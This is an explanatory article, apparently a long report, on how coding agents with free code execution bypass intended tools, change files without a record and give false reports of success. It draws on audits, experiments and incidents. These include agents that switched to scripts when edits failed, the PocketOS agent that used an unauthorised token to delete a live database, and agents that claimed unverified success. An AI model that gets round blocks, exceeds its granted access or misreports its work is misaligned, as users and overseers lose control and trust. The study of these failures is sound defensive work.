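# How coding agents with free code execution go wrong: bypassed workflows, untraceable changes, false reports of success, and code the user cannot review

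## What a coding agent is and where the four failures arise

A coding agent is a language model that carries out tasks by repeatedly calling tools, including tools that edit files and run code. The best-known products are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Software developers adopted these agents first, but use has since spread well beyond them. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026. About a fifth were knowledge workers, whose numbers were growing more than three times as fast as those of developers, and data analysis was among their fastest-growing tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, also found the fastest growth outside software development. Many people who now use coding agents probably cannot write code themselves.

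Four failures recur when a coding agent is allowed to run any code: it does the job in a way its designers did not intend, changes files without recording how, reports work it did not do, and gives the result to people who cannot read the code. All four stem from how the agent operates.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It can act because a program around it, the harness, carries out its requests. The harness also assembles the text the model reads, gives it a list of tools, and decides which requests need the user's permission. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Harnesses vary widely in size. Mini-SWE-agent, a research system, has roughly 100 lines of code and a single tool, whereas Claude Code has 43 tools.

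Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described how the model and the harness work together in Codex, and other agents follow the same pattern. Suppose a user asks for a new chapter in a manual. The harness combines this request with general instructions and a description of each tool into a longer text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model then either writes a final message to the user or makes a tool call, which is a request such as "show me this file" or "run this command". The harness, not the model, carries out the call and appends the result (the contents of a file, an error message, sometimes nothing at all) to the prompt as text. It then sends the longer prompt to the model, which uses the result to choose its next call. One request can take hundreds of these rounds. The loop ends when the model writes its final message or when the loop reaches a limit on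 the number of rounds, as in the small agent that *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents.

The model therefore has no direct access to the files, only to the text that the tools return about them. If a command prints nothing, the model gets the same empty result whether the command worked or changed nothing. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex replaces the conversation so far with a condensed version once it passes a certain length.

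The agent ends its turn with a closing message, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". This is a completion claim, a statement by the agent that something was done, works or was checked. The model produces it like all its other output, by continuing the text, and the harness ends the turn when it arrives. In the basic loop, no step compares the message with the files. Some harnesses now run a check when the model tries to stop, and Barbaste and colleagues include such guards in their catalogue of recurring designs.

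### Fixed tools and free execution

The calls a harness accepts determine what an agent can do. Traditionally, the harness accepts only a fixed list of tools. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) illustrates this with a simple banking agent that has four tools, which read a balance, withdraw money, deposit money and transfer funds. Each tool contains its own safeguards against prohibited transactions, and the agent can do nothing else. Its log is a series of named operations with amounts and accounts.

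A coding agent usually has an editing tool, which changes files in a form that the harness can record and display. It also has a shell, or command line, through which it can start almost any program on the machine. These programs typically include an interpreter such as Python, which runs code directly. Once the agent can use an interpreter, its list of tools no longer describes the limits of what it can do. A ten-line script can open, rewrite and save a file without using the editing tool. The harness receives the text of the command and any printed output, but it has no record of what changed unless it inspects the files separately.

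*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between the shell and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to models. The shell grants full capability by default, while a connector exposes only the operations that its designer declared. The paper also rates shell history as an unreliable audit trail, whereas connectors provide a structured record of who did what. A sandbox, which restricts the folders the code may write to, helps only partly because the code can still make any change inside those folders.

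Designers accept all this because free execution works, and one shell can replace a long catalogue of special tools. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) tested agents on 729 tasks across three business platforms. Agents with ready-made catalogues, 171 tools in all, completed 33% to 39% of the tasks, depending on the model. Agents with only a terminal and a file system completed 73% to 79%. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh et al., 2026) compared a bare shell with a purpose-built catalogue of 60 tools in a simulated software company. The shell outperformed the catalogue by 22 to 25 percentage points there, and by 5 to 7 points on a second set of tasks from banking, consulting and law. It also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. Adding the catalogue to the shell brought no detectable gain.

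These results do not show that a fixed set of tools must always do worse than a terminal. Bechard and colleagues used existing tool catalogues, and many tasks needed an operation that the catalogue lacked. The catalogue agents came closest to the terminal agents on the platform with the fewest tools, which had seven broad ones. Both studies also graded mainly what the agent produced. A user may also care how the agent produced it, and the case for narrower tools starts from that concern.

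One task in Bechard and colleagues' study, ordering a tablet computer, shows the appeal of a terminal agent. The agent with the catalogue found the tablet but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket and failed the task. The terminal agent ran into badly formed requests and wrong addresses, but it wrote the request to a temporary file, tried other addresses, and placed the order. This persistence was useful here, but it does damage in other settings.

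### An invented example: one thousand orders

In this invented example, an analyst who does not program keeps 1,000 orders in a data tool that lists every change as a named step, which she can read and undo. *DataFlow-Harness* (He, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a real platform of this kind, where an agent can alter a data pipeline only through fixed, checked operations and the user sees the result in a visual editor. Of the analyst's orders, 800 are for $100 each and 200 are for €100 each. Customers have cancelled 50 of the dollar orders.

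A dashboard adds up the amounts and displays the sum in dollars. It initially shows $100,000, which is wrong because it includes the cancelled orders and counts each euro as one dollar. The analyst asks a coding agent to remove the cancelled orders and convert the euro amounts at $1.10 per euro.

| | At the start | Correct result | What the agent left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar orders | 800 × 100 = 80,000 | 750 × 100 = 75,000 | 750 × 100 = 75,000 |
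| Euro orders | 200 × 100 = 20,000 | 200 × 110 = 22,000 | 200 × 100 = 20,000 |
| Total on the dashboard | $100,000 | $97,000 | $95,000 |

The agent calls the step tool, which returns an error. The agent then finds Python on the machine and writes a script. The script reads the orders file, drops the cancelled rows, multiplies every amount whose currency is "Euro" by 1.10, and saves the result over the original. But the currency column in the file contains "EUR", so the script converts no amounts, and it finishes without an error message. The agent tells the analyst that it has removed the 50 cancelled orders and converted the 200 euro orders, and her dashboard shows $95,000.

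The figure is $2,000 too low, about 2%. It does not look wrong, because she asked for orders to be removed and the total went down.

### How each failure hides the next

A bypassed workflow sets off the other failures. The intended workflow is the sequence of tools and steps that the analyst expected the agent to follow, and here it ran through the step tool. When that tool failed, the agent could have stopped and said so, but it took another route. Its instructions may not have told it that the route mattered. Real agents behave similarly. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) examined 136 runs in which a coding agent named Pi had changed an existing Python file. In 75 of them, the log contained what looked like a shell command writing to a file and no successful use of the editing tool. These runs were a selected group, so the share does not measure how common the habit is. *MyPCBench* (2026)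 found that agents operating a computer's graphical applications tend, if they also get a shell and no guidance, to take the answer from the shell and skip the work in the application. Supplying the right tools does not ensure that agents use only those tools. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), only six of twenty-one runs kept exclusively to the tools that the experimenters had attached.

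Because the script wrote to the file directly, the list of steps does not record the change. The file has lost its lineage, the record of which inputs and operations, in which order, produced it. The analyst cannot undo the change because the tool has no step to undo. If the agent had used the step tool, she could also have seen from the list, without any programming, whether a conversion step accompanied the removal.

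With no list to consult, the agent's message becomes the only account of the work in plain language, and half of it is false. The message is also an unsupported claim, meaning a claim of completion for which the agent's own record of actions contains no evidence. The record shows that a script ran without an error, but not that any amount changed. *AgentLens* (2026) reviewed real sessions and found agents that claimed to have changed files when they had not, and agents that said tests had passed when the output showed failures. In Mak and colleagues' simulated company, the most common reason agents with a shell failed was that they declared the task complete without checking it. Published figures on how often agents misreport differ widely.

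The script survives as evidence in the session log. A programmer who compared it with the data might spot the mismatch between "Euro" and "EUR" within a minute. The analyst cannot, and the true message about the removal gives her a reason to trust the false one about the conversion. Her position is no longer unusual. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software engineering whose agent built a healthcare platform that went into real use. Reading the code was never a realistic way for the operator to oversee the agent's work.

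### Ordinary bugs and outside attacks

The mismatch between "Euro" and "EUR" is an ordinary bug. The four failures lie in how the agent made and reported the change. If the script had used the right currency code and the dashboard had shown $97,000, the agent would still have bypassed the step tool and left the file without a lineage, and the analyst would still have been unable to review the code. The agent's message would have been true, but unsupported if the agent had not checked the amounts afterwards. The same bug in a named step that displayed "0 rows changed" would have been a small nuisance.

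The agent also gets little feedback about bugs of this kind. Ivanov and colleagues gave an agent, using models from 2025, only a shell and asked it to run business processes in a live company database. Mistakes in the code, such as a wrong field name, produced error messages that the agent could act on, but mistakes in the business result mostly didn't. In one run, the agent was told to order only from American vendors. It filtered for vendors with words like "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the database had a field for the country, and the code still ran. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solutions were right or wrong.

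The orders example was not an attack, because no adversary manipulated anything. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) uses the term "attack surface" for anything an adversary can manipulate to influence the agent's decisions or the harness's actions, such as project files or the agent's instructions, tools or stored memory. The analyst's request was legitimate, the data were genuine, and the agent was trying to finish the job, so defences that screen out hostile input would have had nothing to block.

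Developers have seen the same behavior in their own models. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it did so because the model was less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done, and sometimes continued without asking permission, using outside tools even where that could be unsafe. The model was also less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

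## How an agent leaves the intended workflow

In the orders example, the agent wrote its Python script only after the step tool returned an error. This sequence follows from how the agent loop works, so even a model that is neither hostile nor defective can produce it. It appears many times in the logs of real agents.

### From a failed call to a working script

An agent starts to leave the intended workflow when the tool it was meant to use is missing, fails, or suits the job badly. The simplest case is a missing tool, which kept Bechard and colleagues' catalogue agent from ordering the tablet.

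Whether a call to an existing tool fails depends largely on how the model writes it. A tool call is text in a set format, with a labelled field for each item of information, and the harness rejects any call that does not fit the format. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes one such failure in the coding agent Pi, whose editing tool takes a list of edits, each consisting of the old text and the new text. In the failed calls that Ronacher inspected, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got both texts right but added a field that the tool does not have, so the harness rejected the whole call. This never happened when Ronacher gave the model a fresh, simple request, but about one attempt in five failed when Ronacher continued one user's long session.

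A one-in-five failure rate matters because agents make many edits. If each call failed independently with a probability of 0.2, the chance of at least one failure in ten calls would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real failures probably cluster, because a session that causes one failure is likely to cause another.

Older Claude models did not make this mistake, and neither did the OpenAI models that Ronacher tested. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trains its newer models in a harness like Claude Code, which has a simpler editing format and repairs many malformed calls without reporting an error. Such training would rarely penalise an extra field. The same call could then succeed in one product and fail in another. The failures disappeared when Ronacher switched on a strict mode, which appears to stop the model from generating fields that are not in the format.

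A working tool can also be a poor fit for the task. To replace a name in fifty files, the model must write out at least fifty editing calls, whereas one short script can make all the changes.

When a call fails, the error message enters the prompt like any other text, without pausing the session or alerting the user. A message about a badly formed request looks much like one about a missing permission, and the model must judge from the wording alone whether to try again. According to Ronacher, it usually does. Most of the time the user wants this, since debugging consists largely of reading error messages and trying something else.

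If the intended tool keeps failing, the agent usually tries a shell script next. The script only has to follow the syntax of its programming language, and models have probably seen far more Python than examples of any one harness's editing format, so it tends to run. The agent then has a success message in its log and carries on with the task.

### An audit of public agent runs

The clearest evidence that agents take this path comes from an experiment in *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) that was designed to improve coding agents by giving them a plan at the right moment. An agent that is fixing a bug usually reads code and runs tests for some time before it changes the program. In the experiment, the harness held back the agent's first request to edit a source file while a second, stronger model read the log up to that point and wrote a repair plan. The agent then continued with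 the plan in its prompt. Only a request to the editing tool that named a source file triggered this planning step.

Patel and colleagues tried the method with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open-weight model, on the 500 real bug reports of SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents. The plan raised the share of solved tasks by 16.8 percentage points in the OpenHands harness and by 14.8 points in the SWE-agent harness, but by only 6.0 points in the Pi harness. Patel and colleagues suspected that the agent in Pi sometimes changed source files through the shell before it made a working call to the editing tool, so the harness had no request to hold back. They did not measure how often this happened.

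*Before the First Edit?* examined that question using the published logs. In Pi, the planning step failed to start in 239 of the 500 runs, and in 136 of those the agent still changed an existing Python file. The audit then examined what had happened to the editing tool in these 136 runs.

| What the log of the run contains | Runs |
|---|---|
| A changed Python file and no planning step | 136 |
| An error from the editing tool on one of the changed files | 128 |
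| The same formatting error in that call | 125 |
| A later shell command that appears to write to the same file | 90 |
| At least one such command that reported no error | 76 |
| A change to the file that the log confirms | 7 |

Almost every run that bypassed the planning step therefore contains a failed edit. The 125 identical errors occurred because the model supplied plain text where Pi's editing tool accepts only a structured entry. The same tool rejected the calls from Claude Opus 4.8, which got the format wrong in a different way. In one run on Django, a web framework, three editing calls on the same file returned the plain-text error. The agent then ran two shell commands that named the file, neither of which reported an error, and its finished work included a change to that file.

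The last row is small because the logs record commands and their output but not the state of the files. A command that reports no error may have changed nothing. The audit counted a change as confirmed only when the agent had happened to read the same passage, with the same command, immediately before and immediately after, and the text had changed. Of the 211 commands that looked as if they wrote to a file without error, nine, in seven runs, had a confirmed change. For the other 202, the logs don't show whether the file changed. Seven is therefore the minimum number of runs in which a file changed, and 90 is the number of runs with the suspicious sequence. Neither figure is an estimate of how often agents do this in general.

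The search that produced the count of 90 was also narrow, and it left the changed file unexplained in 47 of the 136 runs. When the audit widened the search to include file copies and Python scripts, it found a likely route for the change in 46 of those 47 runs. Python was involved in 24 of the 46.

With the same model and tasks, the planning step started in 465 runs in SWE-agent and 486 in OpenHands, compared with 261 in Pi. This suggests that the model turned to the shell in Pi mainly because Pi rejected its calls to the editing tool, and that it would use an editing tool that accepted them. The comparison is not conclusive, because the harnesses also differ in their instructions and in what they count as a source file. The audit also included runs of small models on real bug reports, with a simple editing tool and a restricted shell. The agent changed a source file in 51 of those runs,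 and each time it made the first change with the editing tool.

The audit is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and no second person checked how the logs were classified. Django and the mathematics library SymPy account for 61 of the 90 runs. The model used is far weaker than those behind the leading commercial agents. Ronacher found that stronger models can also fail at Pi's editing tool, but did not examine what they do next.

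### Complaints from users

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported the same switch to Python on the company's support forum. *Edit tool issues in Cursor CLI*, a complaint about a version from October 2025, describes edits that failed more and more often until the agent wrote a script to make the change. Cursor's staff replied that the editing tool had recently had reliability problems.

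In *Editing with code instead of tools*, a user with a version from January 2026 describes an agent that kept changing files by running Python, which hid the changes from view. The user had seen models from both OpenAI and Google do this. The user's standing instructions already said to use the editing tools, but the agent did so only after two further reminders in the chat. It sometimes said that a settings file blocked it from editing directly, but the user checked that file and found it empty.

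Users also complain about how agents make bulk changes. In *Why does Cursor use sed for bulk code edits*, a user asked why the agent so often uses sed, a shell program for altering text, to make many similar changes. One reply blamed repeated failures of the built-in tools. *Code changed generated by python script is not included in summary file*, about a version from April 2026, describes an agent that finds a pattern across several files and writes a script to change them all. A staff member said it is a known limitation that the list of changed files Cursor shows for review covers only edits made with its own tools. The staff member advised telling the agent to edit files directly instead of using scripts, and said this usually helps but is not guaranteed to work.

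Forum complaints show that the behavior also occurs in agents other than Pi and with larger models. They also suggest that an agent may choose a script for bulk changes even when nothing has failed, which the audit could not capture. They cannot show how common the behavior is, because people rarely post about sessions that went as expected.

### Why the agent does not stop and ask

In the basic loop, an agent can ask a question only by writing a closing message, which ends its turn with the task unfinished. Some harnesses offer a separate tool for questions, but the model still has to choose that tool over another attempt at the task, and its training may well favor the attempt.

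*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested this tendency with 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, applying the correct fix to the program before the agent started. The agent should have noticed this and left the program alone, though changes to tests, comments and documentation did not count against it. Five models, most of them in their makers' own harnesses, made unnecessary changes to the program in 35% to 65% of cases.

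Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent correctly left the program alone.

| Instruction added to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

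Telling the agent to check first did not help by itself, and it made matters worse for GPT-5.4 mini. Telling the agent that making no change could be a correct outcome did help. The logs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest why. The agent recognised that the bug was already gone in 79.5% of runs when told to reproduce and fix it, and in 81.0% when given the option of changing nothing. Yet the share of runs in which it left the program unchanged rose by 15 points with that option. So in many runs, the agent had found that there was nothing to fix and edited the program anyway.

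Higher reasoning effort did not solve the problem either. GPT-5.4 mini left the program unchanged in 61.5% of runs at its lowest setting and 65.8% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the tendency, which they call action bias, to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Nearly all of those tasks require a change, so the model gets little practice at declining to make one. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model differently.

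The helpful instruction, which gave agents permission to change nothing, also made them more likely to leave broken code alone. In 150 further tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues applied a faulty fix, so that the program still needed work. With no added instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly changed nothing in 70.7% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With permission to change nothing, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. Because the agents often left broken code alone as well as editing sound code, their behaviour looks more like poor judgement of when a job is finished, combined with strong sensitivity to how the user frames the task, than a plain bias towards action.

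The study measures whether an agent edits, not which tool it uses, so it is only indirect evidence about bypassed workflows. It does suggest that when a tool fails, the agent has no indication that stopping would count as success. A second experiment from 2026, reported in *Door's Locked, Try the Window*, tested something closer to a bypassed workflow. Agents whose task required changing a read-only file often completed the task anyway, and only an explicit instruction to stop and report reliably prevented this.

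### What a written rules file does

If the wording of a request matters this much, users could write the limits down once in a rules file, a page of standing instructions in the project folder that most coding agents read. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested whether such a file keeps agents within stated boundaries. Dhuri, an independent researcher, registered the hypotheses and the analysis before running the agents in October 2026.

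The file had 278 words. Four agents, namely Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, worked on small programming projects with the file, without it, or with a neutral text of the same length. Three of them, all but Gemini CLI, also faced four situations with a boundary:

- a service that refused a request, next to an older route that the documentation marked as off limits;
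- an expired password-like token, next to a more powerful one that the agent had not been given and a command that would destroy data;
- a planted instruction to send the agent's token to another address;
- a project file that recommended an unknown software package.

For these situations, Dhuri added a rule about the relevant boundary. Dhuri also switched off the products' own permission prompts, to measure the effect of the file alone, and put a gate in front of the simulated service. The gate was an ordinary filter, with no language model, that blocked and logged forbidden requests.

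With the gate in place, agents tried to cross it in only 5 of 90 runs, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode with the DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked them all. With the neutral text and no gate, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of another 45 runs. When access to a service was refused, the agent stopped and reported the refusal in 44 of 45 runs.

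This last result differs sharply from the experiment with read-only files. One likely reason is that Dhuri's agents were plainly refused, and the documentation next to the refusal marked the alternative as off limits. An agent that meets a locked file during a routine bug fix gets a short error message and has to work out whether anyone meant to keep it out. The models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

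Dhuri's test cannot show whether the rules file made a difference. In the three situations that involved a network service, an error in the launch script put all runs with the rules file and all runs without any file behind the gate, leaving no ungated runs to compare. Each group also had only 15 runs per situation, fewer than the 20 Dhuri had required for a verdict. The OpenCode runs do hint at an effect. Without the file, OpenCode sent the powerful token it had found to the service in all five runs. With the file, which forbade using credentials the agent had not been given, the token reached the service in none of the five, though the gate had to block an attempt in one of them.

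The file made Codex worse at ordinary programming work. One of its rules required that any operation that might run twice, such as a payment, carry a unique key so that a repeat has no effect. Another told the agent to do exactly what each task asked. Codex applied the first rule to requests for which the tasks had not mentioned a key, and the share of Dhuri's hidden tests that its code passed fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported the task complete although its code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. The other three agents had the same file, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

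Agents can follow an instruction file even when it contradicts the existing code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents with a rules file that no longer matched the project. Claude Code followed the existing code in only 7.5% of its choices and Codex in 0.8%. Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code to 94.4% for Claude Code and 88.3% for Codex.

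Written rules thus strongly influence agents, but their effect depends on the wording, the model and the rest of the prompt. A gate does not depend on these, but as Dhuri points out, it works only for boundaries that somebody was able to list beforehand.

### The PocketOS deletion

A boundary that nobody had listed contributed to the best-known accident of this kind. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reported that on 24 April 2026 a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and recent backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Nearly everything public about the cause comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who described the event in a long post on X.

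According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in the credentials that give a program access to a service. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using a token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that Crane did not know it also allowed deletions. Railway asked for no confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

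PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old copy, and its customers could not find the bookings of people who had come to collect a car. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

The steps match those of the failed edit. The agent received an error as text, looked for another way to finish the task, and had a general-purpose means of doing so. In this case, though, the agent could delete the live database. Nobody had decided to allow that. It was possible because the agent could read a token that granted more access than the token's owners believed.

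When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote what newspapers called a confession, saying that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and had broken every principle it had been given. This text is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. Like any completion claim, it was generated by continuing the text in the model's prompt, which contained the log of the deletion, a set of safety rules and an angry user's demand for an explanation. A list of broken rules is a likely continuation of that prompt whether or not the rules affected the earlier choice. The log records the agent's calls and perhaps some of the reasoning it wrote at the time, but not why the model produced one call rather than another.

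Some statements in the text can be checked. For instance, the log should show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request. But nobody can now inspect the model's earlier state to confirm that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test copy. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, cautions that Crane's account is not wholly reliable because it relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself.

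Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports Crane's argument that Cursor's safeguards and PocketOS's written rules failed at the same time. The agent's confession, as printed by Financial Express, quotes an order never to guess and a rule against running destructive commands in git, a program that keeps the history of code, unless the user requests them. A human colleague would presumably apply the git rule to databases too, but the agent made that comparison only afterwards, when Crane asked what had gone wrong.

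### When a workaround is a failure

There are good reasons not to treat all this as misbehavior. If the editing tool is broken and a script makes the right change, the agent has saved the user time. To the user, most of the runs in the audit probably look like cases where a tool rejected a correctly intended edit over a formatting detail and the agent made the edit another way. The terminal agent that ordered the tablet succeeded through the same persistence. An agent that stopped at every error would be of little use for work that runs unattended for hours, and the results on half-fixed programs show that encouraging agents to hold back can leave broken code unrepaired.

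The objection holds where the intended route only served to produce the result. A programmer who keeps the project in git can list every changed line afterwards, whichever tool made the change, and loses little when the agent uses a script. Often, though, the route does something that the result cannot replace. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, the editing tool also triggered the plan. An agent that changed the file through the shell might have made a good edit, but it went without help that raised the success rate by about 15 points in other harnesses. The analyst's step tool kept a list that let her check and undo each change. In such cases a correct result does not make up for the bypass, because the route was meant to protect against wrong results.

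It also matters why the route was closed. A formatting error is a malfunction, but a read-only file, an expired credential or a refused request may be a restriction that someone chose. An agent that gets around such a restriction overrules that person, even if the outcome is good. The PocketOS agent would still have been at fault if the volume had held only test data, because it used a credential that no one had given it for the task and took a step that it could not reverse.

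Error messages rarely make clear whether a block is accidental or deliberate. A missing permission may be an oversight that the user would gladly correct, or it may be the only thing protecting a live system. When the message is ambiguous and the next step is hard to undo, stopping to ask does much less harm than guessing wrong. Designers can help by stating in the refusal message that the block is deliberate and telling the agent to stop and report. This kind of instruction worked in the experiments of 2026.

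Even a harmless workaround becomes a failure if the agent doesn't report it. A user who reads "the editing tool failed, so I changed the files with a script" can check the files or object. In nine runs across all conditions of Dhuri's test, OpenCode sent the service a token it had found, and in three of those runs its closing message did not mention this. The Cursor user whose agent blamed an empty settings file was arguably worse off, because the agent gave them the wrong cause.

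## Changes made without a record

When an edit fails and the agent makes the change with a script instead, the user may be unable to see what changed in the file or restore the earlier version, even if the change is correct. Most harnesses display only the changes made with their own editing tools, and many save only those changes.

### What a lineage record contains

A file's lineage has one entry for each operation that produced a new version. A complete entry records the operation and its parameters, fingerprints of the input and output, the author and the time. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file's entire content, so identical files have the same fingerprint and changing even one character produces a different one.

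Suppose the record for the analyst's orders file had two entries before she asked the agent for help. The first was her import of the shop's export, which had 1,004 rows, and the second was her removal of four duplicates, which left the 1,000 orders. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| | Import | Removal of duplicates | The agent's script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input fingerprint | 3f9a | 81c2 | no entry |
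| Operation | load the shop's export | delete repeated rows | no entry |
| Parameters | all rows | same order number | no entry |
| Output fingerprint | 81c2 | d07e | no entry |
| Author | analyst | analyst | no entry |
| Time | Monday, 9:02 | Monday, 9:05 | no entry |

The output of the import matches the input of the next step, so anyone can follow the chain to its end at d07e. If the orders file now has a different fingerprint, say 5b16, its content has changed since Monday at 9:05. The mismatch does not show how much changed, because correcting one misspelled name and deleting every row would both produce an unrelated string. It also does not identify the program, the person or the reason, and nobody can compute the old content from a fingerprint.

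The analyst can count 950 rows in the new file, but to check that the agent deleted only cancelled orders, she needs the 50 deleted rows, which she cannot reconstruct from that file. She can recover them only from a snapshot or an untouched copy of the shop's export. With the export, she could repeat the two recorded steps and use the fingerprint d07e to confirm that she had rebuilt the right version.

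A missing entry can also cause errors later. Suppose the script had converted the euro amounts correctly but left "EUR" in the currency column. A colleague who saw that label and found no conversion step could reasonably convert the amounts again. Each €100 order would then count as $121 instead of $110, and the dashboard would show $99,200 instead of $97,000.

The session log partly makes up for this, since it records the script and when it ran. It does not record the file's contents before and after the change, and the same gap hampered the audit of Pi's logs.

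### After an edit and after a script

When an agent calls an editing tool, the harness receives the file name, the old text and the new text before the file changes. It can therefore save the old version, show a diff, let the user accept or reject each change, and restore the old text on request. When the agent edits files by running a script, the harness does not get this information in advance.

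| | Edit through the editing tool | Write from a script |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the changed file | recorded | only if the command or its output contains it |
| Old and new text | both, as a diff | usually neither |
| Accept or reject | for each change | usually not available |
| Undo | from the saved version | only if the harness saves files by some other means |

In *Agent edits made via the terminal (script/shell writes) don't appear*, a Cursor user, danpetreamd, reported that the agent had changed several files by running Python in the terminal. The changes were on disk and visible in git, but they were missing from Cursor's review display, where users accept or reject each edit. The user had deliberately left changes unstaged in order to review them, and complained that being able to review an edit depended on how the agent had made it. The user proposed comparing the files before and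 after each of the agent's turns, whatever program had changed them. Cursor's staff answered as they had answered the earlier complaint about the list of changed files. They called it a known limitation and advised steering the agent away from scripts.

Microsoft's code editor VS Code has a similar limitation to Cursor's. Its documentation page *Review and revert agent changes* warns that the list of pending edits includes only edits made with supported editing tools, and tells users to separately inspect changes made by terminal commands and scripts.

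A failed undo does more harm than an incomplete display. *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a post by _Z11 on Google's developer forum, describes an accident with Antigravity, Google's agent-based coding environment. The agent wrote a one-line Python command to transform many files at once, but the command opened each file for writing, which emptied it, before reading it. About 54 source files lost their content, some 6,000 lines in all. When the user clicked the option to undo all changes up to that point, nothing happened, and no error message appeared. Restoring the files from git brought back the last committed version but lost the work done since.

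The agent had also reported a successful build. The report was true but out of date, because the agent had built the program before emptying the files. A record that tied the build to a fingerprint of the files would have immediately shown that they had changed since.

Both accounts are users' reports. Cursor's staff confirmed how the review display behaves, but the person who replied on Google's forum said they could not reproduce the Antigravity accident and asked for the version and the logs. The faulty command is easy to check, since it will empty a file on any Python installation.

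### What vendors' checkpoints cover

Most coding agents automatically take snapshots, usually called checkpoints. Whether a checkpoint helps after a script runs depends on what triggers the checkpoint and how much of the project it contains.

Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt, but it tracks only the files that its own editing tools change. According to Anthropic's documentation, rewinding cannot undo changes from shell commands and usually does not restore edits by subagents, which are helpers that do part of an agent's work. If the agent has worked only through scripts since a given prompt, the rewind menu does not offer to restore the code. If it has used both scripts and the editing tools, rewinding restores some files and leaves the rest as the scripts left them. The resulting combination of files may never have existed before and may not run. The same limit applies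 to programs that developers build on Anthropic's agent software. According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, the feature tracks changes from three tools, which write files, edit files and edit notebooks.

Tabnine says that its command-line agent does not create a checkpoint when a shell command modifies files. The agent also creates none in YOLO mode, in which it acts without asking for approval, so the users who supervise it least lose this protection.

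According to Google's *Checkpointing*, Gemini CLI saves a snapshot of the whole project when the user approves a tool that modifies files, such as either of its two editing tools. Restoring the snapshot should therefore also reverse any changes a script made afterwards, provided the agent made an ordinary edit first.

Nous Research's Hermes Agent also takes a checkpoint before certain shell commands, including those that delete, move or overwrite files, but not before running a Python script. The analyst's orders would have been unprotected unless another action in the same turn had already triggered a checkpoint.

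Other vendors save more in order to cover changes made by scripts. Salesforce creates a checkpoint after every tool call, including commands. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a checkpoint captures the complete state of a project along with any connected databases. Rewinding in GitHub's Copilot CLI restores the entire workspace, which undoes changes made by shell commands. GitHub warns that rewinding also reverses the user's own manual edits since the snapshot and deletes any new files. Someone who works in the same folder as the agent can therefore lose hours of work by undoing one bad command.

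"Undo" does not mean the same thing in all of these products, and in several the button fails in exactly the cases where the agent used its most powerful tool. A user who cannot tell the products apart by their menus may well assume that it works the same way in each.

### What git catches and misses

Vendors commonly recommend git for anything beyond quick recovery. Users save versions deliberately as commits, and git can then compare the current files with any earlier commit, no matter which program made the changes.

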